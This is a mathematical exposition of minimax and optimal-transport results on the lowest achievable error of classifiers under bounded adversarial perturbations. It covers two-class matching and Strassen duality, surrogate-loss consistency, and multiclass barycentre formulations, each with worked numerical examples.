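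König's theorem has a short proof of its own, which constructs a cover from a largest matching. The construction follows all paths that start at unmatched class-0 points, go to class 1 along edges outside the matching, and return to class 0 along edges of the matching. The cover consists of the class-1 points that these paths reach and the class-0 points that they do not.

Every point in this set has a partner in the matching. For class-1 points, this is because swapping the edges along a path to an unmatched point would give a larger matching. No matching edge has both ends in the set, because a path that reaches the class-1 end continues to the class-0 end. The set therefore has at most m points. It also touches every edge, because any path that reaches the class-0 end of an edge either arrived along that edge or can continue along it.

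For example, let class 0 have points at 0, 2 and 3 and class 1 have points at 1, 5 and 6.

| Budget ε | Confusable pairs (class 0, class 1) | Largest matching | Optimal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (0, 1), (2, 1) | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1 | the same and (3, 1), (3, 5) | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3/2 | the same and (2, 5), (3, 6) | 3 | 1/2 |

At ε = 1/2, the smallest cover consists of the class-1 point at 1. The learner misclassifies this point and predicts label 1 only for x ≥ 4. A classifier that also predicts label 1 on [1/2, 3/2] makes no errors on the original data, but the attacker can cause errors at both 0 and 2.

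Bhagoji and colleagues used the matching as a benchmark for networks trained to separate classes 3 and 7 of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). With 2,000 training images per class, they gave each pair a cost of 1 if its Euclidean distance exceeded 2ε and 0 otherwise, then found the pairing with the lowest total cost, which gives the minimum possible loss. Adversarially trained networks had a higher loss than this minimum, and the gap widened as ε grew. Training stopped converging when ε exceeded 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated than the other two pairs, since the minimum loss reaches 1/2 only at a much larger ε.

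The true gap may be wider than Bhagoji and colleagues measured, because a stronger attack could raise the networks' loss further. The minimum loss they computed is exact only for the sampled images. On average, the minimum for a random sample is no higher than the minimum for the population, so the minimum loss on new images is likely to be larger.

### The role of Strassen's theorem

For general distributions, Strassen's theorem replaces König's. It is the duality theorem of optimal transport for costs that take only the values 0 and 1, and here it gives

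D_ε(p₀, p₁) = sup_B { p₁(B) − p₀(B^{2ε}) },

where B ranges over closed sets and B^{2ε} is the set of points within distance 2ε of B. The right side is the largest shortage of partners: the class-1 mass in B can form confusable pairs only with the class-0 mass in B^{2ε}. In the six-point example with ε = 1/2, the set B = {5, 6} holds 2/3 of class 1 and has no class-0 point within distance 1, so D_ε = 2/3 and the optimal risk is 1/6.

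Pydi and Jog link this shortage to a classifier. Let A ⊖ ε be the set of points whose closed ball of radius ε lies inside A. On class 1, the classifier withstands every attack exactly on this set, so its adversarial risk is

½[1 − (p₁(A ⊖ ε) − p₀(A ⊕ ε))].

It remains to show that the difference in round brackets has the same supremum as the shortage. Given a closed set B in Euclidean space, let the learner predict label 1 on A = B ⊕ ε. Then B lies inside A ⊖ ε, and A ⊕ ε equals B^{2ε}, so the difference for A is at least the shortage for B. Conversely, given a closed set A, let B = A ⊖ ε. Then B ⊕ ε lies inside A, so B^{2ε} lies inside A ⊕ ε, and the shortage for B is at least the difference for A. Restricting the learner to closed sets does not raise the optimal risk.

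Bhagoji and colleagues consider more general attacks. The adversary may move each input x to any point in a set N(x), and the cost of pairing x with x′ is 1 if N(x) and N(x′) are disjoint. Their theorem holds on Polish spaces if each N(x) is closed and non-empty and N is upper hemicontinuous, which means that any open set containing N(x) also contains N(x′) for all x′ close enough to x. Under the same conditions, some classifier attains the optimal risk.

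The optimal risk is 1/2, no better than guessing, exactly when D_ε = 0. Pydi and Jog show that this happens if and only if W∞(p₀, p₁) ≤ 2ε. They also use Markov's inequality to derive a bound from the Wasserstein distance W_p of finite order p:

R*(ε) ≥ ½[1 − (W_p(p₀, p₁)/(2ε))^p].

This bound is often too loose to be useful, as the next example shows.

### Two normal distributions

Let p₀ and p₁ be normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, and let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Without an attacker, the best classifier predicts label 1 for x ≥ 0 and has error Q(1) ≈ 0.159. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can cause an error on any class-0 input with x ≥ −0.5, and such inputs have probability Q(0.5) ≈ 0.309 within class 0. By symmetry, class 1 has the same adversarial error, so the classifier's adversarial risk is about 0.309.

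A suitable coupling shows that no classifier does better. Shifting the density of p₁ to the left by 2ε = 1 gives a normal density with mean 0, whose overlap with the density of p₀ has area 2Q(0.5) ≈ 0.617. The coupling pairs the overlapping part of p₀ with points 1 to its right, where it fits under the density of p₁, and pairs the rest arbitrarily. At least 61.7% of the pairs are confusable, so the optimal risk is at least half of 0.617, which is again 0.309.

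The same argument gives R*(ε) = Q(1 − ε) for any ε < 1. The risk reaches 1/2 at ε = 1, where the attacker can shift both classes onto the same distribution. When ε > 1, the threshold at 0 has adversarial risk above 1/2, so a constant prediction is better.

Moving all of p₀ to the right by 2 is an optimal transport plan for the Wasserstein distance W_p of every finite order p, so W_p = 2. With ε = 0.5, this plan produces no confusable pairs, and Markov's inequality gives a negative bound.

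The best threshold in this example is 0 for every ε < 1, but in other cases the optimal classifier changes with ε. If both classes have mean 0 and their standard deviations are 2 and 1, the learner should predict the wider class when |x| ≥ m. Pydi and Jog show that the best m is where the wider density at m + ε equals the narrower density at m − ε. Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 moves m from 1.36 to 2.35 and the optimal risk from 0.339 to 0.455.

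In several dimensions, Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for normal classes with means μ and −μ, a common covariance matrix and any closed, convex, symmetric set of perturbations that includes small moves in every direction. A linear classifier is always optimal. If the covariance matrix is the identity and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the attack shrinks every coordinate of μ towards 0 by up to ε. The optimal risk is Q evaluated at the length of the resulting vector.

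For μ = (1, 0.3) and ε = 0.5, the attacker can erase the second coordinate's signal entirely, so the robust learner should ignore it:

| Classifier | Error without attack | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 0.3), optimal without attack | 0.148 | 0.337 |
| First coordinate only, optimal under attack | 0.159 | 0.309 |

No classifier achieves both 0.148 and 0.309, so the learner must trade accuracy against robustness.

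### Unequal class frequencies

Now let class 0 be T times as frequent as class 1, with T ≥ 1. Pydi and Jog extended the formula in 2022 to

R*(ε) = (1/(T + 1)) [1 − inf_q D_ε(q, p₁)],

where q ranges over probability distributions with q(B) ≤ T p₀(B) for every set B. Class 0 has T units of mass for every unit of class 1, and the attacker may choose which unit of it to pair with class 1. This is an unbalanced transport problem, because part of the larger class stays unpaired.

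The matching proof works for the finite case with almost no change. If the two classes have n₀ and n₁ points, all of equal weight, the optimal risk is m/(n₀ + n₁). For general distributions, Pydi and Jog prove a version of Strassen's theorem for two measures of unequal mass. They start with linear programming duality for finitely many points, approximate other measures on a countable dense set, and obtain an optimal coupling as a limit.

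In the normal example, if class 0 is three times as frequent as class 1, the optimal threshold without an attacker is 0.55 and the error is 0.127. With ε = 0.5, the threshold moves to 1.10 and the optimal risk rises to 0.223. Always predicting the more frequent class has a risk of 0.25.

### Equilibrium between learner and attacker

The formula gives the learner's best guarantee when the learner moves first. If the attacker moves first, with distributions p₀′ and p₁′ within W∞ distance ε of p₀ and p₁, the learner's lowest error at equal frequencies is ½[1 − TV(p₀′, p₁′)], where TV is the total variation distance. The minimax theorem therefore amounts to the identity

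D_ε(p₀, p₁) = min TV(p₀′, p₁′).

Pydi and Jog prove this identity on Polish spaces in which every two points have a midpoint, at half their distance from each. Given an optimal coupling of the classes, an attack can move both members of each confusable pair to their midpoint and leave all other mass in place. No point moves farther than ε, and the attacked distributions share a mass of at least 1 − D_ε, so their total variation distance is at most D_ε. Conversely, given any two attacked distributions, we can pair each point of their common mass with itself and trace each pair back to the original inputs. These inputs are at most 2ε apart, so D_ε is at most the total variation distance.

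What the two players can attain depends on the space. In Euclidean space there is an equilibrium in the full sense: an optimal classifier and a worst-case pair of distributions, each a best response to the other. The proof uses the set function v(A) = p(A ⊕ ε), which satisfies

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B),

because a point within ε of A ∩ B is within ε of both sets. Huber and Strassen proved a minimax theorem in 1973 for statistical tests with set functions of this kind, known as 2-alternating capacities.

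On other Polish spaces with midpoints, the game still has the same value in either order of play. When the two classes are equally frequent, the theorem guarantees a worst-case pair but not an optimal classifier. When they are not, it guarantees neither. In both cases, a δ-approximate equilibrium exists for every δ > 0.

Pydi and Jog state the 2ε formula for all Polish spaces, but it fails on a space with only two points, at distance 1. Put one class at each point and let ε = 1/2. The attacker cannot move anything, so the optimal risk is 0. But the points are within 2ε of each other, so D_ε = 0 and the formula gives 1/2. The cost used by Bhagoji and colleagues gives the correct value because it depends on whether the sets of points the attacker can reach from each class intersect. With that cost, the attacker can use any shared destination in place of the midpoint, so when closed balls are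 compact, the two orders of play have the same value even in spaces without midpoints.

### Surrogate losses

Minimising the number of errors is computationally intractable in general, so adversarial training minimises a substitute. The learner fits a real-valued function f, predicts the class from its sign, and pays a surrogate loss φ(yf(x)), where y = −1 for class 0 and y = 1 for class 1. Let P₀ and P₁ be the class distributions multiplied by the class frequencies. The adversarial surrogate risk is

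R_φ(f) = ∫ sup_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} φ(f(x′)) dP₁(x) + ∫ sup_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} φ(−f(x′)) dP₀(x).

Frank and Niles-Weed assume that φ is non-negative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous, and that φ(α) tends to 0 as α grows. The exponential loss e^(−α), the hinge loss max(0, 1 − α) and many non-convex losses satisfy these conditions. The function f may take the values ±∞, since the exponential loss has no finite minimiser at a point where only one class occurs.

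Suppose that the attacker has changed the class distributions to P₀′ and P₁′, and let η(x) be the resulting conditional probability of class 1 at x. A learner who knows η minimises ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α) over α at each point. Let C_φ(η) be the infimum. The theorem, for any two finite Borel measures on Euclidean space, is

min_f R_φ(f) = max { ∫ C_φ(η) d(P₀′ + P₁′) : W∞(P₀, P₀′) ≤ ε, W∞(P₁, P₁′) ≤ ε }.

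Frank and Niles-Weed call this minimax theorem strong duality. An optimal f and an optimal attack both exist. A function f* and an attack (P₀*, P₁*) are both optimal if and only if they satisfy two complementary slackness conditions:

- the attack is a worst case for f*, so it achieves both suprema in R_φ(f*);
- at almost every attacked point, f*(x) minimises ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α) for the attacked probability η(x).

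The normal example with equal frequencies, ε = 0.5 and the exponential loss satisfies both conditions. Shifting each class by 0.5 towards the other gives normal distributions with means −0.5 and 0.5, and η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The learner's best response is f(x) = ½ log(η/(1 − η)) = x/2. This function is increasing, so the attacker's best response is to shift class 1 left and class 0 right by the full 0.5, as above. The common value of the two problems is e^(−1/8) ≈ 0.882. Without an attacker, the best function is f(x) = x, with a risk of e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. Under attack, the risk of f(x) = x rises to 1, the same as for f = 0.

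The optimal attack in this example does not depend on the choice of loss. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that there is always an attack that is optimal for every loss φ satisfying their assumptions. They also construct a single function η̂, defined at every point the attacker can reach. For any such φ, minimising η̂φ(α) + (1 − η̂)φ(−α) over α at each of these points gives an optimal f.

#### Transferable attacks

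An adversarial example made for one neural network often fools another network trained for the same task. The slackness conditions suggest an explanation. They imply that every optimal attack is a worst case for every optimal f, so the attack depends on the data distribution rather than on a particular model.

The argument extends to nearly optimal models. Suppose R_φ(g) exceeds the minimum by δ. Against a fixed optimal attack, g's loss is at least the best response's loss, which equals that minimum. An attack designed for g can therefore raise its loss by at most δ more than the fixed attack does.

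This explanation is weaker for networks trained without an attacker. Attacks transfer between these networks too, but their adversarial risk may be far above the minimum, so δ may be large. Frank and Niles-Weed leave open how to compute the optimal attacks. They suggest updating the model and the attack together during training, whereas standard adversarial training searches for a new attack on each version of the model.

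#### Where the proof uses two classes

For a non-convex φ, the risk R_φ is not convex in f. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore replace φ(f) and φ(−f) with two separate functions h₁ and h₀, which need only satisfy

ηh₁(x) + (1 − η)h₀(x) ≥ C_φ(η) for every x and every η in [0, 1].

The relaxed problem is convex. When the data lie in a compact set, Fenchel's duality theorem turns it into the attacker's problem, and a limit argument extends the result to all other distributions.

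The remaining task is to recover a single function f from h₁ and h₀. Frank and Niles-Weed first do this for the exponential loss, where the solution determines η̂(x). By complementary slackness, an optimal attack moves class-1 mass to points within reach where η̂ is lowest, and class-0 mass to points where it is highest. For any other φ, the smallest minimiser of ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α) is non-decreasing in η, so the same destinations are the worst ones and the attack remains optimal.

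This last step relies on η being a single number. With three classes, the conditional probabilities at a point form a vector, and vectors have no natural order. The point within reach where class 1 is least likely need not be the worst point for class 1 under every loss, because the loss can also depend on how the remaining probability is split between the other two classes.

The matching proof also depends on having only two classes. If three points, each from a different class, are pairwise confusable, their graph is a triangle. Its largest matching has one edge, but its smallest vertex cover has two points, so the equality in König's theorem fails. Pydi and Jog wrote in 2022 that it was unclear how to extend their version of Strassen's theorem and their equilibrium results beyond two classes.

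### When lowering the surrogate risk also lowers the error

A loss is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of functions whose adversarial surrogate risk approaches its minimum also has an adversarial classification risk that approaches its minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that a continuous φ with the earlier properties is adversarially consistent if and only if

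C_φ(1/2) < φ(0).

No convex loss satisfies this condition, because convexity gives ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(0) for every α. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* shows that the corresponding condition without an attacker is C_φ(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. The exponential and hinge losses meet this second condition, so they fail against an attacker only because of the case η = 1/2, where both classes are equally likely.

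The failure occurs, for example, when both classes are uniform on the closed ball of radius ε around the origin, with equal frequencies. Predicting the same label everywhere gives the optimal adversarial risk, 1/2. Let f_n equal 1/n at the origin and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can move every class-0 input to the origin and every class-1 input away from it, so f_n has an adversarial risk of 1. Yet its surrogate risk, φ(−1/n), tends to φ(0), which is the minimum surrogate risk for a convex loss.

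The condition C_φ(1/2) < φ(0) rules this out by keeping the minimisers of ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α) at least a fixed distance from 0 for all η. The ρ-margin loss min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)), with ρ > 0, satisfies this condition. Its minimum risk in the example above is 1/2, but f_n has a risk of 1 for every n, so the sequence does not approach the minimum. The shifted sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(α − τ)), with τ > 0, also satisfies the condition, and the result for this loss confirmed a conjecture by Meunier and colleagues.

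The proof of consistency uses the minimax theorems for the surrogate and 0-1 losses to compare the two risks point by point under an optimal attack. Pydi and Jog's Euclidean theorem for the 0-1 loss requires the class distributions to have densities. Frank and Niles-Weed removed this assumption and showed that some Borel classifier is optimal.

#### Uniqueness of the optimal classifier

Convex losses can still be adversarially consistent for particular distributions. Two optimal classifiers that assign label 1 on A₁ and A₂ respectively are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains A₁ ∩ A₂ and lies inside A₁ ∪ A₂ also gives an optimal classifier. Suppose the data have a density and φ is consistent without an attacker but satisfies C_φ(1/2) = φ(0), as the usual convex losses do. Then φ is adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when all optimal classifiers are equivalent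 in this sense. Natalie Frank proved this in her work on the uniqueness of the adversarial Bayes classifier, another name for the optimal classifier.

The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if and only if, under some optimal attack on the 0-1 loss, the points with η = 1/2 have total probability zero. In the normal example with ε = 0.5, the shifted classes are equally likely only at x = 0, so the classifier is unique and the exponential loss is consistent. At ε = 1, the optimal attack makes the two classes identical, and η = 1/2 everywhere. Predicting label 0 everywhere and predicting label 1 everywhere are both optimal, but many classifiers between them are not, and the exponential loss is not consistent.

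#### Risk bounds

Consistency gives no rate of convergence. A risk bound does, by limiting the excess classification risk, the amount above the minimum, in terms of the excess surrogate risk. Without an attacker, if |η − 1/2| ≥ a at almost every point, then

excess classification risk ≤ (excess surrogate risk) / (φ(0) − C_φ(1/2 − a)),

whenever the denominator is positive. For the ρ-margin loss one can take a = 0, and the excess classification risk is at most twice the excess surrogate risk. For the exponential loss the denominator is 1 − √(1 − 4a²), so a = 0.3 gives a factor of 5 and a = 0 gives no bound.

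In 2025, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* extended linear bounds of this kind to adversarial risks. For adversarially consistent losses, the bound holds for every distribution. For other losses, including convex ones, a linear bound holds if η is bounded away from 1/2 under an optimal attack. This condition holds when the classes are more than 2ε apart, because η is then always 0 or 1.

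The normal example does not meet that requirement, since η passes continuously through 1/2 at x = 0. A third bound covers such cases and applies whenever the loss is adversarially consistent for the distribution, but its rate depends on the distribution. No bound for convex losses can hold uniformly over all distributions, because such a bound would make these losses adversarially consistent, which they are not. It is not known whether any of the three bounds is the best possible.

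## Minimax theorems for three or more classes

The dual formula for a fixed loss holds for any number of labels. A labelled data point is a single point of the data space, which with K classes consists of K copies of the input space, and the proof never uses the value of K. Ibrahim, Rozas and Gebraeel (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine*, apply the formula to a linear classifier that gives each class c a weight vector M_c and predicts the class with the highest score M_c · x. Its loss at an input x with label y is

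f(x, y) = max_c { M_c · x + 1[c ≠ y] } − M_y · x,

where 1[c ≠ y] is 1 if c and y differ and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero when the true class outscores every other class by at least 1. Moving a data point costs the distance between the two inputs, plus a fixed amount k if the label changes.

For each label, the loss is a maximum of linear functions of x. Let S be the steepest slope of any of them, which is the largest dual norm of a difference M_c − M_y. If the inputs range over all of Euclidean space, an attacker who pays λ per unit of transport cost gains nothing by moving an input when λ ≥ S and can gain without limit when λ < S. For N labelled observations (x̂_i, ŷ_i) and p = 1, the dual formula therefore becomes

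L(ρ) = min_{λ ≥ S} { λρ + (1/N) Σ_i max_y ( f(x̂_i, y) − λk · 1[y ≠ ŷ_i] ) }.

An extra class only adds terms to the maxima. Training minimises this expression over the weights and λ together, which is a convex problem. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues on highly imbalanced data, the resulting classifier outperformed robust classifiers that separate one class at a time from the rest. The learner still moves first in this problem, and the number of classes matters only when the adversary moves first instead.

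### The triangle

Suppose each of three classes has one point of mass 1/3, the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle of side 2, and ε = 1.1. The closed balls of radius 1.1 around any two corners overlap, because the midpoint of each side is at distance 1 from both ends. But the three balls have no common point, because even the centre of the triangle is 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 from each corner.

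Since every two corners are confusable, a deterministic classifier can protect at most one of the three points, so its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. Predicting the same label everywhere achieves this value.

A randomised classifier lowers the adversarial risk to 1/2. Where two balls overlap, it gives each of the two classes probability 1/2, and elsewhere in each ball it predicts that ball's class. It is therefore right with probability at least 1/2 wherever the attacker moves a point. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, prove that no classifier has a lower risk. Their attack moves half of the mass at each corner to the midpoint of each adjacent side. Each midpoint then holds equal masses from two classes, so no classifier can be right about more than half of the mass there.

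If the attacker moves first, the value is 1/2 for both deterministic and randomised classifiers. A learner who knows the attack can predict the most likely class at each point and gains nothing by randomising. The value for randomised classifiers is therefore 1/2 in either order of play, while for deterministic classifiers it is 2/3 if the learner moves first and 1/2 if the attacker does. Once ε reaches 2/√3, the attacker can move all three points to the centre, and the risk is 2/3 for both kinds of classifier in either order.

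Every pair of the triangle's corners lies within 2ε of each other at both ε = 1.1 and ε = 1.2, but the optimal risk over randomised classifiers is 1/2 at ε = 1.1 and 2/3 at ε = 1.2. The two-class transport formula depends only on which pairs lie within 2ε, so no formula of that kind can cover three classes. The norm also matters. If the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the balls are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Such boxes always have a common point if every pair overlaps, so the triangle's configuration cannot occur.

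The gap also depends on the class frequencies. Let the corners have masses w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, still with ε = 1.1. García Trillos and colleagues show that the optimal risk is 1/2 if w₁ < 1/2 and 1 − w₁ otherwise. In the first case, the attacker moves mass (w_i + w_j − w_k)/2 from each of classes i and j to their midpoint, where k is the remaining class. For masses 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, these amounts are 0.25 for classes 1 and 2, 0.15 for classes 1 and 3, and 0.10 for classes 2 and 3. In the second case, the attacker pairs all the mass of the two smaller classes with part of the largest, and the learner's best strategy is to predict the largest class everywhere. A deterministic classifier still protects at most one class, so its lowest risk is always 1 − w₁. The gap is therefore 1/2 − w₁ if w₁ < 1/2, and zero otherwise.

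### Why two classes show no such gap

With two classes, a random threshold turns any randomised classifier into deterministic ones with the same average adversarial risk. Let q(x) be the probability of label 1 at x, draw t uniformly from [0, 1], and predict label 1 wherever q(x) > t. The attacker can cause an error on a class-0 input exactly when q exceeds t somewhere within ε of it. The probability of this is the supremum of q within ε, which is also the randomised classifier's worst-case loss on that input. The same argument applies to class 1 with 1 − q in place of q. At least one threshold therefore gives a deterministic classifier whose adversarial risk is no higher than that of q. With three classes, a single number no longer describes the prediction at a point, so one threshold can't be applied in this way.

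Linear programming gives a second explanation when there are finitely many data points. For each data point, let ψ be the probability of a correct label that the learner guarantees. If several points from different classes can reach a common location, their values of ψ sum to at most 1. The learner maximises the average of ψ under these constraints. With two classes the constraints form a bipartite graph, and some optimal solution uses only the values 0 and 1, which is König's theorem in another form. In the triangle at ε = 1.1, the only optimal solution is ψ = 1/2 at every corner.

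### The attacker's problem as a search for groups

García Trillos and colleagues prove a minimax theorem for any number of classes. The learner may choose any Borel measurable randomised classifier, and the loss is the 0-1 loss, 1 minus the predicted probability of the true label. The attacker pays the transport cost out of the gain instead of facing a budget. With the earlier cost function c_ε, this penalty becomes a per-point budget. The theorem has three conditions on the cost:

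- changing a label has infinite cost;
- the cost c of moving an input is lower semicontinuous, with c(x, x) = 0;
- if the inputs x_n stay in a bounded set and the costs c(x′_n, x_n) stay bounded, then some subsequence of the pairs (x′_n, x_n) converges.

The third condition prevents mass from escaping to infinity at bounded cost. It holds for c_ε when closed balls are compact, and for powers of the distance on Euclidean space.

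Let P_i be the input distribution of class i multiplied by the class frequency, and let P_i′ be its attacked version. A learner who replies to the attack predicts, at each point, the class with the most mass there. The total mass that this learner classifies correctly is |ν|, the mass of the smallest measure ν that is at least as large as every P_i′. The attacker wants |ν| to be small without paying too much for transport, and so solves

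B = min { |ν| + Σ_i T(P_i, P_i′) : ν ≥ P_i′ for every i }.

The optimal risk, net of the transport cost, is 1 − B. García Trillos and colleagues call the problem of finding B a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is the probability distribution with the lowest total transport cost to several given distributions. In the generalised problem, ν can have any total mass, and each class has to match only part of it. In the triangle at ε = 1.1, ν has mass 1/6 at each midpoint, so B = 1/2. Once ε reaches 2/√3, ν has mass 1/3 at the centre, so B = 1/3.

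To turn this into a transport problem, one can slice ν into layers according to the classes that share them. Suppose three classes have masses 0.3, 0.7 and 1 at some point, so that ν has mass 1 there. All three classes share a layer of 0.3, the second and third share the next 0.4, and the third class fills the last 0.3 alone. A layer shared by a set A of classes corresponds to a group of data points, one from each class in A, that the attacker brings to the same place. The cheapest meeting place for the group costs

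c_A(x_A) = inf_x Σ_{i∈A} c(x_i, x).

Each unit of such a group adds 1 + c_A(x_A) to B, where the 1 represents the one class in the group that the learner still classifies correctly. The attacker therefore groups all of the data to minimise the total cost.

A multimarginal transport problem couples more than two distributions. García Trillos and colleagues combine all the groups into one multimarginal problem with K identical marginals. Half of each marginal is the data distribution, and the other half is an artificial "ghost" element that fills the empty places in groups of fewer than K points. With two classes and the cost c_ε on Euclidean space, the ghost element is unnecessary, and the problem reduces to the earlier 2ε formula.

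An attacker can sometimes cause more errors by merging points into smaller groups. Suppose ε = 1.2 in the triangle example, and each corner has an added point from a different class, 2 units farther out on the line from the centre through that corner. All six points have mass 1/6. Merging the three corners at the centre causes two errors among the six points, since the outer points then have no partners. Pairing each corner with its outer point causes three. No attack can cause more, because the learner can classify all three outer points correctly under any attack.

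### Recovering the classifier and the attack

In the dual problem, each data point x of class i has a value g_i(x). The learner maximises Σ_i ∫ g_i dP_i subject to

Σ_{i∈A} g_i(x_i) ≤ 1 + c_A(x_A)

for every set A of classes and every choice of data points x_i. Optimal values give an optimal classifier through

f_i(x) = max(0, sup_{x′} { g_i(x′) − c(x′, x) }),

where x′ ranges over the support of P_i, the smallest closed set that carries all of its mass. With a per-point budget, f_i(x) is the highest positive value of g_i at any class-i data point within ε of x, or 0 if there is none.

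These probabilities add up to at most 1. To see this, let A be the set of classes with f_i(x) > 0, and choose a data point x_i from each. By the dual constraint, the sum of g_i(x_i) − c(x_i, x) over A is at most 1 + c_A(x_A) − Σ_{i∈A} c(x_i, x). This is at most 1 because x is one of the possible meeting places, so c_A(x_A) ≤ Σ_{i∈A} c(x_i, x). The learner can give any leftover probability to any class.

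If the attacker moves a data point x′ of class i to x, the probability of a correct label plus the transport cost is at least g_i(x′), by the definition of f_i. Averaging over the data shows that the classifier guarantees B against every attack. Moving each group in an optimal grouping to the common point with the lowest transport cost gives an optimal attack. In the triangle at ε = 1.1, g_i is 1/2 at every corner, and the formula gives the classifier described above once the leftover probability in each ball is assigned to that ball's class. The journal version of the formula did not guarantee non-negative values, and García Trillos and colleagues later corrected it.

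They first prove the equality behind this construction for bounded Lipschitz costs, where Sion's minimax theorem applies because the objective is linear in each player's variables and one player chooses from a compact convex set. They then handle other costs by approximating them from below.

An optimal attack always exists under the three cost conditions, but the formula for f_i gives a Borel measurable function only in some cases, for example when c is continuous or the data set is finite. With a per-point budget and t ≥ 0, the set where f_i exceeds t is the expansion by ε of a set of data points, and such expansions need not be Borel sets. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* addresses this problem. According to Kim and Kwon, its main result is that an optimal Borel classifier and an optimal attack both exist for symmetric costs that satisfy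 the conditions above, including c_ε.

### Cross-entropy and other convex losses

In October 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos extended the minimax theorem to losses ℓ(v, i) that are non-negative and convex in v, where v is the vector of predicted probabilities and i is the true class. At least one v must give a finite loss for every class. The cross-entropy loss −log v_i, which engineers usually use to train neural networks, meets these conditions. The conditions on the cost are the same as before, except that the theorem also allows a cost capped at a constant.

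Their dual problem, up to a change of sign, sets a ceiling u_i(x) on the loss, net of transport cost, that the attacker can cause at a data point x of class i. The learner minimises Σ_i ∫ u_i dP_i. Suppose the attacker brings together points x_i from the classes in A, in proportions m_i that add up to 1. The learner's best reply has loss ℓ_A(m) = inf_v Σ_{i∈A} m_i ℓ(v, i), and the cheapest meeting place costs c_A(x_A, m) = inf_x Σ_{i∈A} m_i c(x_i, x). The ceilings must satisfy

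Σ_{i∈A} m_i u_i(x_i) ≥ ℓ_A(m) − c_A(x_A, m)

for every set A, every choice of data points and all proportions m. The infimum of the dual problem equals the learner's best guaranteed loss, and the order of play does not matter.

The proof uses convexity of the loss at each location x. Let U_i(x) be the infimum of u_i(x′) + c(x′, x) over the data points x′ of class i. The learner needs one prediction v with ℓ(v, i) ≤ U_i(x) for every class. The constraints guarantee only that, for each choice of class weights m, some v satisfies the weighted average of these inequalities. A minimax theorem for functions that are convex in v and linear in m then gives a single v that satisfies the averaged inequality for every m, and therefore the inequality for each class.

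For the cross-entropy loss, the optimal classifier is

f_i(x) = exp(−U_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(−U_j(x)).

This is the softmax formula, which many networks use in their last layer. If the cost is the distance divided by a constant τ, each f_i changes by at most 1/τ per unit of distance. The theorem assumes that the resulting classifier is Borel measurable, which is automatic for continuous costs but not for c_ε. The optimal classifier may not be unique even if the loss is strictly convex, because predictions at points farther than ε from all data never affect the risk.

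With a per-point budget, the substitution ψ_i = exp(−u_i) simplifies the cross-entropy problem to

minimise −Σ_i ∫ log ψ_i dP_i subject to Σ_{i∈A} ψ_i(x_i) ≤ 1,

where the constraint applies whenever the balls of radius ε around the points x_i have a common point. These are the constraints for the 0-1 loss, and only the objective has changed. Replacing log t by (t^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) gives a family of losses that starts from the 0-1 loss at α = 0 and approaches cross-entropy as α tends to 1. In the triangle with equal masses, the lowest adversarial risks are as follows.

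| Budget ε | 0-1 loss, deterministic | 0-1 loss, randomised | α = 0.75 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from 1 to just below 2/√3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.636 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| 2/√3 and above | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.961 | log 3 ≈ 1.099 |

The choice of loss can also change the optimal classifier. With masses 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 and ε = 1.1, predicting the largest class everywhere minimises the 0-1 loss, for a risk of 0.4. That classifier has infinite risk under cross-entropy because it gives the other two classes probability zero. The optimal classifier under cross-entropy guarantees probability 0.6 for the largest class and 0.4 for each of the others, and its risk is about 0.673.

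For cross-entropy, the attacker's problem is again a generalised barycentre problem, but a penalty replaces the requirement ν ≥ P_i′. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence ∫ log(dP_i′/dν) dP_i′. ν may now be smaller than P_i′ in places, which adds to the penalty.

### Lower bounds for trained models

The lower bound that the dual value gives for trained models depends on the loss. A bound for the 0-1 loss also holds for cross-entropy, because 1 − v ≤ −log v, but it can be much weaker. In the triangle at ε = 1.1, the 0-1 bound is 0.5, while the exact value for cross-entropy is 0.693.

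García Trillos and García Trillos computed such bounds for three classes of 20 points each, drawn from normal distributions in the plane. The bounds rose with ε and with α, up to the risk of a learner who gives each class probability 1/3. The optimal classifiers for the 0-1 loss and for cross-entropy differed noticeably only near the boundaries between the classes, where the cross-entropy classifier tended to give more probability to a point's own label. Starting the solver from the solution for a smaller α made it converge much faster.

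The number of constraints grows quickly with group size. With 50 images of each of four digits, there are up to 15,000 pairs of images from different classes, 500,000 triples and 6.25 million quadruples. For the 0-1 loss, two earlier papers explored ignoring all groups with more than a fixed number of classes. Dropping constraints can only lower the learner's minimum, so the result is still a lower bound, though it may be loose. In the triangle at ε = 1.2, keeping only pairs gives 1/2 instead of 2/3. If the attacker can bring ten equally frequent classes to one point, the true value is 0.9, but pairs alone give a bound of 0.5 and groups of up to three give 2/3.

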